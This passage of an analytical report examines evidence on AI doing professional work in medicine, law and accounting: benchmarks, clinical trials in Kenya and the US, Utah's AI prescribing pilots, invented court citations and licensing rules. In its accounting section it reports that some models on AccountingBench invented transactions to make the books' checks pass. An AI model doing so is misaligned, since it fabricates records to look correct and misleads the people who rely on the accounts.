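The trend at OpenAI is also hard to interpret. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If researchers keep delegating harder work, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that people do delegate substantial work. In May, more than 70 per cent of users of Codex, the company's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Researchers may also withhold tasks they expect agents to fail, which would inflate the success rate.

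Naam is probably right that time horizons are a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised today. Their implications for 2030 depend on how fast they grow. If the 80 per cent horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, it reaches the 1,000 hours of the company audit in spring 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 38 hours by the end of 2030, which is enough for a week's assignment but far too short for the audit. If Naam is right that performance is improving more slowly on real tasks than on test tasks, seven months is the more plausible doubling time, and even that may be too short.

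Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is closer to Naam's view of the present. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

### When checking costs more than AI saves

OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly despite these failures. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. An agent that fails more than half the time can be worth having if people can quickly tell when it has failed.

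The condition is easy to write down. Suppose a task takes a professional T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and a failed result has to be redone from scratch. With AI, the professional spends time on briefing and checking, plus T hours in the cases that fail. AI saves time if

briefing time + checking time < p × T

For a three-hour task with a 46 per cent success rate, AI saves time on average if briefing and checking together take less than 83 minutes (46 per cent of three hours). The limit is higher when a failed result can be repaired instead of redone.

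If a memo would take a lawyer five hours to write, and she can brief the AI in no time and check its work in half an hour, using AI saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. If she has to trace every fact back through the client's files, checking might take four hours, and the AI would have to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to save any. The quiet failures on AA-Briefcase require this slower checking, because a reviewer can find a missing detail only by reading the sources that the model should have read. Checking may get harder in this way as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are less obvious.

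Checkers also miss errors. Suppose 7 per cent of memos are wrong, the rate that the MIT data imply for the end of 2030, and a half-hour check catches four-fifths of the errors. The lawyer saves a little over four hours per memo, but 1.4 per cent of memos still go out with an error. If each of those memos costs the firm the equivalent of 300 hours in lost fees, compensation and extra work, the saving disappears. The lawyer's own memos would contain some errors too, so the relevant comparison is between the two error rates, but a firm that doesn't know either rate has good reason to keep checking thoroughly.

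An employee who saves time by using AI may leave others to fix its mistakes. Jones reports a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, in which 40 per cent had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month, which they or a colleague then had to redo. The researchers put the cost at $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The estimate rests on what workers recalled about their colleagues, and it dates from 2025, before the best current models. But whichever model is used, an employee can gain by passing on a weak draft quickly even when the firm loses.

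Firms can limit these costs by giving AI only work that it does reliably and people can check quickly. If an eighth of a profession's hours went on such tasks and AI succeeded at 80 per cent of them, it would do a tenth of the profession's work, which is the threshold for deployment at scale. It could reach that threshold while failing most of the assignments in GDPx.

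## Doctors: diagnosis, trials in clinics and permission to practise

Doctors have begun to test AI in controlled trials, the same way they test new treatments. These trials provide evidence from real work with patients, which tests such as GDPx cannot. In simulations, AI diagnoses difficult cases far more accurately than generalist doctors, but the gains measured in clinics have been smaller. The law lets AI treat patients by itself only in a few narrow experiments.

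### Microsoft's simulated patients

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system uses a language model that plays several roles to debate the possible diagnoses and the value of further tests. Each case starts with a short description of the patient. The system then asks a question or orders a test, and another AI agent answers from the case record. Each test adds to an estimated bill. The system revises its list of possible illnesses after each answer and continues until it settles on one.

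MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, it scored 80.3 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for the doctors. Its tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests.

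Most of this ability comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 per cent of the journal cases right, at about $8,400 per case. Microsoft's arrangement of roles added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier version got 85.5 per cent of the journal cases right. The new study is valuable mainly because it adds ordinary emergencies and lets the doctors consult reference works.

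The comparison still favours the AI, because Microsoft tested generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would normally give to specialists or a team. The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, so a score of 36 per cent doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose two-thirds of their patients.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes other weaknesses in the emergency cases. They include only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, so they leave out the many people whom a doctor examines and sends home. The AI playing the patient's file could make up an answer when the record did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the other records are wrong anywhere near as often, some of the doctors' and the AI's answers were correct but counted as mistakes.

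The simulation also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't test the ability to calm a frightened patient, notice that he is short of breath, or find out whether the treatment worked. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, already expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

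### AI that interviews patients before a visit

Google has already tried its own system, AMIE, at the same Boston hospital. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it. AMIE then sent the patient's doctor a summary with a list of possible diagnoses.

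Among the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the appointment, no chat had to be stopped. The supervising doctors noted one invented statement and clarified medical points in five chats, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The patient's final diagnosis, which the researchers looked up eight weeks later, was first on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 56 per cent of cases, in the top three in 75 per cent and in the top seven in 90 per cent, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*.

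Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the doctors', but they found the doctors' plans more practical and cheaper. AMIE and the doctors did not have the same information, since AMIE could not examine patients or read their full medical records, and the doctors could read AMIE's summary. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. It is good evidence that AI can take a patient's history under supervision, but without a comparison group it can't show whether patients did better.

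In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu discusses a randomised trial that measured doctors' time. The trial assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. Consultations after the chatbot were about 29 per cent shorter, but the appointments were very short anyway, so this saved little more than a minute each.

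### The Kenyan trials

The most informative evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger. The officer must read the warning before continuing but does not have to follow it.

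Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which supplied the model. The reviewers judged care from written notes, which the tool prompts officers to improve, so the result may overstate the gain. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

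A randomised trial then tested whether fewer errors made patients healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

The raw figures can be misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but 9 per cent of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The trial therefore did not prove a benefit, but it was too small to rule one out because so few patients in either group got worse.

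A better diagnosis could matter enormously to a patient and still not show up in results measured after 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a suspicious heart sound in an infant during a visit and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery.

The trial used GPT-4o, which was already old in 2025, so a current model might do better. But the quality of the advice was only part of the problem, because officers often didn't follow it. Experts judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of them and ignored 23 per cent. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

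### Whether a doctor improves on the AI

American experiments suggest that doctors, too, are slow to take an AI's advice. In a trial of 50 doctors in late 2023, a chatbot working alone scored 90 per cent on written cases, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Proves Superior to Doctors in Disease Diagnosis by 16%*. Doctors who could use it scored 76 per cent, and those with ordinary reference sources scored 74 per cent. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, found that doctors disregarded the chatbot when it disagreed with them.

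A second trial gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment, such as what to do when a scan happens to reveal a mass in the lung. Stanford University's *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI chatbots* (2025) reports that doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, and that both did better than doctors without one. Neither trial found that doctors working with an AI did better than the AI alone.

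These results weaken the common assumption that a human check always makes AI safer. They don't show that a hospital could remove the doctor, because somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts.

Patients are bad at supplying those facts on their own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of common medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than those who used whatever they normally would at home, and no better at choosing where to seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition in the vast majority of cases when given the descriptions directly. One of the researchers, a family doctor, explains in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that users left out details or overlooked the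 right answer when the chatbot mentioned it.

Better conversation design could fix some of this. AMIE leads the interview, asks about gaps in the story and repeats its understanding back to the patient, which ordinary models tend not to do. According to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), researchers at Dartmouth had six ordinary models draft replies to patients' messages. The drafts were warm but went straight to diagnosis and treatment where a doctor would have asked when the pain started.

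### Which parts of a doctor's work AI does now

| Part of the work | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Interviews some patients by text before a visit | Supervise, and question patients who can't use a text chat |
| Examination | Suggests what to check and analyses some images | Listen, feel, and take samples |
| Diagnosis | Beats generalists on written cases and checks clinicians' notes | Make the final diagnosis in nearly all real care |
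| Treatment | Suggests plans, and in Utah handles some prescriptions | Choose a plan that the patient can afford and will follow |
| Procedures | Very little by itself | Operate, give injections, deliver babies |
| Responsibility | None | Hold the licence and answer for mistakes |

AI could therefore reach professional level in diagnosis well before 2030 and still be unable to hold a family doctor's post, but it could do a tenth of the profession's hours without holding one. A family doctor in the Dartmouth report receives roughly 500 messages a week and often works until 9.30 in the evening. If he spends two hours on messages five evenings a week, an AI that halved this time would save him five hours, more than a tenth of a normal working week. Using AI to write notes and draft replies requires no new law, because the doctor still signs everything.

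### What permission to practise requires

An AI that treats patients without a doctor's approval must overcome four legal and financial obstacles. The first is licensing. American states decide who may practise medicine, and their laws assume that only licensed people prescribe, as Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* explains.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and states can't waive its rules. By July 2026 the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot but said it intended to take a restrained approach, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*.

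Somebody must also be liable when a patient is harmed. Doctors carry insurance and can lose their licences, but a court can't discipline a model, so a company, a supervising doctor or both must take responsibility. Payment is another constraint, because American health insurers mostly pay for services that a licensed clinician provides. A company that can't bill insurers for its AI's services has to charge patients directly.

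### Utah's experiments

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI past these obstacles. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the state's licensing division to waive particular rules for one company and one product. Each agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first medical pilot, which started in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions. Doctors review at least the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines, after which the AI can send renewals in that group by itself if the office agrees. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the others to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations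 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 per cent.

On those figures, the AI could have handled about 66 per cent of all requests correctly by itself, and would have renewed about another 6 per cent too readily. That would not meet the terms set for Legion Health, another company, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 cases and then 99 per cent over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

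On 5 October 2026 Utah went a step further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and fill in a medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how the checks loosen:

| Patients | Who checks the prescriptions |
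|---|---|
| First 100 | A doctor approves each one before it goes out |
| Next 400 | The AI sends them, and a doctor reviews them every week |
| After 500 | A doctor checks at least 10 per cent once a month |

Before the AI can progress, the office also requires at least 95 per cent agreement between doctors and the AI, and no case in which the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it, such as pregnancy. A serious injury returns the whole system to full review.

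Every prescription still carries a doctor's name, even if no doctor saw it before it went out. Companies need malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and patients keep their right to sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, had criticised the Doctronic contract as unclear about who is accountable for injuries. Payment is easier to deal with because patients pay Nolla themselves, about $5 a month for the app and around $50 a month if they want a custom-mixed medicine. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

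Doctors have resisted. Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic from the news and asked the state to suspend it. The state refused but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before starting its pilot, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

Unlike Utah, which lets AI replace a doctor's work in a few narrow areas, Kenya lets AI improve the work without replacing any of it. Its health ministry and other authorities approved AI Consult, a tool that checks nearly every kind of complaint. A clinical officer still makes each decision, so no one had to waive a licensing law. The tool spread quickly through Penda's clinics but did not save the officers time. The median consultation in the trial took 11 minutes with or without it.

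### How long staged approval would take

AI could not do a tenth of American doctors' work by renewing prescriptions alone. A tenth is 207 million hours a year. If each renewal takes a doctor five minutes, AI would have to handle about 2.5 billion a year to reach that total, or more than seven for every American. It would also need to treat common illnesses.

Utah approved two pilots in October that let AI start a new treatment, one for acne and one for pelvic floor exercises. Suppose general practice consists of 50 common problems and each needs its own pilot. At two new pilots a year, Utah would approve the last in 2050. If the number of new pilots doubled every year, the total would pass 50 in 2030, but many would still be under full or weekly review when that year ended. Doctors were still checking every Doctronic renewal in July, six months after the launch.

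Harder conditions would also take longer than acne, because more cases are needed to establish safety when mistakes are serious. If a system makes no dangerous error in n cases, its true rate of such errors is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. A clean record over Nolla's first 500 patients would be compatible with a dangerous error in as many as one in 167 patients. That rate is tolerable when prescribing a cream that may cause redness or peeling, but not when assessing chest pain. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to review 30,000 cases of chest pain and find no dangerous errors.

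Large hospitals could supply such numbers. Utah has agreed on future pilots with two major health systems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Legislation may take longer. Even with both extensions, Nolla's agreement can run only until October 2029, so Utah must change its law to make the practice permanent, and other states must then follow. Texas and Wyoming have introduced similar waivers, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license medical AI outright. A general licence, like the one a new doctor gets after residency, would be much faster than approving one condition at a time. On present evidence, AI is far more likely to reach a tenth of doctors' hours by 2030 through notes, messages and preparation for visits than by treating patients on its own.

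### Radiology as a precedent

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists are in great demand. Deena Mousa reports in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025), an article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015.

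This happened although the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Mousa gives three main reasons. Most products detect only a few conditions and do worse in hospitals than in tests. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let the products work without a radiologist. And radiologists spend most of their time on work other than interpreting images, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients; one study of three hospitals found that interpretation took only 36 per cent of their time. Hospitals have also ordered more scans as reading them became quicker, so greater productivity has not reduced the need for radiologists.

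Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women gives him some support. Software sorted the scans by risk, so most needed one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers.

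Radiology is a weaker guide to what today's systems can do. A program that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray can't read the patient's history or suggest a treatment. A general-purpose model can attempt both, so it could take over a larger share of the job. Google's tests of easy questions found that such models are still least reliable at interpreting images, which may protect radiologists for longer than doctors who work mainly from conversation and notes. Radiology is a better guide to permission and employment. After ten years of good test results, American regulators and insurers were still not persuaded to do without the radiologist, and hospitals that adopted AI went on hiring.

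## Lawyers and accountants: quality of work, errors and who may sign

Lawyers and accountants work mainly with documents, so AI can attempt a much larger share of their work than of a doctor's. Much legal and accounting work doesn't require a licence. Current models get most of the details of an assignment right, but they seldom produce work that a partner could send out unchanged.

### Tests on legal assignments

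Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. It contains more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 grading criteria, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). In one task, the model reads the contracts of a company being sold and reports which business partners could object to the new owner.

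Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Three AI judges grade each piece of work, and a judge passes it only if it meets every criterion. The current version also checks the work against the source documents for hallucinations, statements that the model made up. A single hallucination that would mislead the reader on a point of substance reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added this check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which drafts lawyers prefer.

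| Model, early December 2026 | Criteria met | Serious hallucinations per task | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | $39.84 |

Muse Spark met the most criteria of the four models, but it also hallucinated by far the most, making about 200 serious false statements over the 120 tasks. Astra for Law made about four.

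The public tasks have about 62 criteria each. If the private ones are similar, a typical Astra for Law draft misses three or four points. If those misses were independent, the model would complete only about 3 per cent of tasks without a miss. It passed 21 per cent, so its misses must be concentrated in some tasks. Most drafts still need correcting, but adding three points to a report is much less work than rewriting it, provided the lawyer can tell which three are missing.

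Vals AI, another testing company, runs Harvey's private tasks with different judges and no separate penalty for hallucinations, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on 19 November, passing 27.1 per cent of tasks and meeting 96.3 per cent of criteria. Harvey has had to remove 17 criteria that nobody could have met. One such criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so faults in the test could have lowered earlier scores by several points.

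Models do far better on narrower legal questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported in October that ChatGPT and three specialised legal products were all more accurate than a group of lawyers on the 200 questions of American law in Vals AI's *VLAIR*. Scores can also be high on larger tasks. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6 per cent of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law at the first attempt, according to Mercor (2026), a company that makes tests and training data for AI. Nearly every model scored zero on the legal part of GDPx two months later, so a single figure for AI's ability in law would mean very little.

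### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers already use AI widely enough that its mistakes appear in public court records. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American decisions.

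People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. That last figure is about one for every 3,200 American lawyers. It can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

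Vaquill found a dollar amount for the penalties in 158 of the American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

In the *Flycatcher* trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more invented cases after the court questioned him. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, so the client lost without a trial, and that in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. She also wrote that she did not oppose using AI for research and writing.

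Another federal judge in New York imposed no penalty in October on a lawyer who had cited one invented case and admitted that he hadn't checked it. The lawyer had withdrawn the citation when confronted, and a magistrate judge had already warned him. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that he had still broken Rule 11, the federal rule on court filings, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on.

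Specialised legal research tools still hallucinate, even though they look up real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Current models are probably better, since OpenAI's models had low rates on Harvey's tasks. Software can also check whether a case exists, so wholly invented cases should become rarer. It is harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, because a lawyer usually has to read the case to find out.

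### How one wrong entry affects later months

Accounting mistakes are harder to notice, because the books can look in order even when an entry is wrong. Penrose, a software start-up, showed this in 2025 with AccountingBench, a test in which models had to close a real software company's books month after month. Closing the books means recording missing entries, matching the ledger to bank statements and other records, and putting each cost in the right period before finalising the month's figures. The best models' balances were close to a human accountant's at first, but differed by more than 15 per cent within a year. Some models invented transactions to make the checks pass.

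Suppose a company buys a machine for $36,000 on 1 January and expects to use it for three years. The company should record the machine as an asset and charge $1,000 of its cost against profit each month, but an AI model records the whole amount as a repair. When the company buys a second machine at the same price on 1 March, the model looks up how it recorded the first one and repeats the error.

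| Month | Correct cost | Recorded cost | Error in the month's profit | Assets missing from the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1,000 | $36,000 | $35,000 too low | $35,000 |
| February | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 too high | $34,000 |
| March | $2,000 | $36,000 | $34,000 too low | $68,000 |
| April | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 too high | $66,000 |

Every entry balances, and the cash in the ledger matches the bank statement in all four months. The February and April profits are wrong even though the model made no new mistake in those months. The error also affects decisions outside the accounts if a bank lends against the company's assets, or a manager cuts the repairs budget because of the January figures.

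Models tend to get amounts right more often than accounts. Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, asked 12 models to reconstruct 118 real ledger entries from seven organisations that deal in crypto-assets, choosing from a median of 569 accounts per task. In each model's best of three attempts, 97.8 per cent of the amounts were correct, but only 56.3 per cent of the main accounts were. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did best, getting 56.8 per cent of entries fully right in at least one of three attempts.

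These results probably understate the models' accounting ability. The graders marked answers against the organisation's records, which may reflect its own habits, and could reject an answer for combining two entries into one. A new employee would have the same difficulty in the first week, but could ask a colleague.

### Closing a month's books

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this work. Mercor built it with Ramp, a company that sells financial software. Accountants with a median of 11 years' experience invented ten companies, each with records as they stood at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks. The model receives a short request and must find the relevant files itself, about seven or eight on average.

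In July, Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, at 56.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent model, but it got only 2.6 per cent of tasks fully right in all eight attempts. No model got more than 21.5 per cent of tasks right at least once in eight attempts, and 58 per cent of the tasks were not solved by any model.

The leading models usually found the right files but misjudged what they meant. Fable 5, for example, mistook a report by a charity's programme director for the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the charity was not yet free to spend. In another task, a law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 on a client's behalf and recorded the money as an expense when it should have been an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 saw that two records of the asset account both showed zero and concluded that no adjustment was necessary.

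Benchek and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly. Scores have since risen quickly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reported a top score of 71.5 per cent in late November, but some of the rise could be because the test now uses 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

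AI looks much closer to professional level in routine bookkeeping. In DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent on 101 tasks, ranging from classifying transactions to closing a month's books. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that models did better than outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions. Both companies sell accounting software, and Digits' own product came first in its test. But Digits' result is plausible, since classifying a card payment requires much less knowledge of the business than deciding whether a donor has lifted a restriction.

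### Tax and audit

In July 2025, the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) correctly calculated fewer than a third of the test's US federal tax returns, even though it had all the necessary information. Models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged who was eligible for tax breaks.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) sets harder questions, mostly about company tax, and lets the model search for the law. In September Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.6 per cent overall, but only 49.2 per cent of its answers met every requirement. It scored 88 per cent on calculations and 73 per cent on forms and filings, so arithmetic is no longer the main weakness.

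Invented sources cost much less here than on Harvey's tasks. Vals AI calculates the score for each question as follows:

score = share of points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that are real)

A tax answer scores zero if it leaves out an essential element, such as the controlling section of the tax code. But an answer that earns 90 per cent of the points with only half its citations right still scores 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, would give no credit for a legal report containing one seriously misleading fabrication. The tax score is therefore a better measure of how much a model knows than of whether a firm could send its answer to a client.

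Fable 5.1's answers were also long, averaging 2,366 words compared with 601 for the experts' reference answers, so a reviewer has about four times as much to read. If each statement needs checking, this could use up a good part of the time saved.

Evidence on audit is older, and there is less of it. *AuditBench* (2025) tested models on company accounts and found that they struggled to explain errors, cite the relevant standards and complete whole audits. APEX-Accounting leaves out audit and tax. A test built from a folder of files also can't reproduce an auditor's dealings with banks and directors. AI will therefore probably reach professional level in bookkeeping first, then in tax returns, and in company audits some time later.

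### What needs a licence

American states generally let only licensed lawyers represent other people in court or give them legal advice, although states define legal advice differently. People may represent themselves, so someone can get help from a chatbot and sign their own court papers. Most states also forbid non-lawyers to own law firms or share in legal fees, so an AI company can sell software to law firms there but generally can't open its own.

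Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021 and now licenses such firms if a lawyer is responsible for compliance. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let approved companies try legal services that its ordinary rules would forbid, including some provided by software. England and Wales reserve only a few activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and certain property and probate work, so anyone there may sell general legal advice.

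In accounting, the licence covers a smaller part of the work. Companies listed on American stock exchanges need a registered, independent firm to audit their yearly accounts, and a partner in that firm is responsible for supervising the audit. Nobody needs a licence to keep a company's books, run its payroll or prepare its monthly figures. Federal law doesn't require an exam for people who prepare federal tax returns for pay, but they must register with the Internal Revenue Service and sign the returns, and they can face a penalty for claiming something without a reasonable basis.

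| Work in the United States | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, payroll and monthly accounts | The company itself, with no licence needed |
| A tax return that a taxpayer prepares with software | The taxpayer |
| A tax return that someone prepares for pay | A registered preparer, along with the taxpayer |
| Legal advice to a client | A licensed lawyer, with exceptions that vary by state |
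| A court filing on behalf of a client | A licensed lawyer |
| The opinion on a listed company's accounts | A registered audit firm |

Laws that require a licence seldom require the licensed person to do all the work. In the 1,000-hour audit described earlier, junior staff do most of the testing and a partner takes responsibility for it. Law firms also delegate work to paralegals and trainees. A firm can give the same work to AI without waiting for a new law, unlike a company seeking permission for AI to treat patients alone.

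### Use by firms and the effect on fees

Firms had begun to adopt AI well before the current models appeared. In a 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to both professions, 26 per cent of legal organisations were using generative AI, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Among tax firms the share had risen from 8 to 21 per cent. Adoption was spreading quickly, but these figures count a firm where a few people use AI the same as one that drafts every contract with it. They are therefore little help in judging how close either profession is to using AI for a tenth of its working hours. Benchek and colleagues cite a Stanford survey of 277 accountants, who reported that AI improved the quality of their work but worried about data security and their jobs.

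The cost of running the models is hardly an obstacle. Astra for Law costs $7.33 per task on Harvey's test, about the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time at most American rates. The way firms charge may be a bigger obstacle. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they actually spend.

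At $400 an hour, the five-hour memo described earlier costs the client $2,000. If the lawyer only has to check an AI draft for half an hour, she can bill only $200. Her firm loses $1,800 unless she fills the other four and a half hours with paid work. If she charges a fixed price of $1,000 instead, the client pays half as much and the firm earns five times as much per hour of her work. Firms that bill by the hour therefore have a reason to delay adopting AI, while those that charge fixed fees have a strong reason to adopt it quickly. Competition should push more firms towards fixed fees, at least for work that clients can easily compare.

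A few new firms already sell work done mostly by AI. In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the courts. Its letters start at £2. The client must approve each step, and the regulator did not allow the system to propose case law, where the obvious danger is that AI will invent citations. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the firm does. Garfield.Law handles one simple, repetitive kind of claim, so it is better evidence that a regulator will accept such a firm than that AI can replace a general practice.

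### How much work one person can sign for

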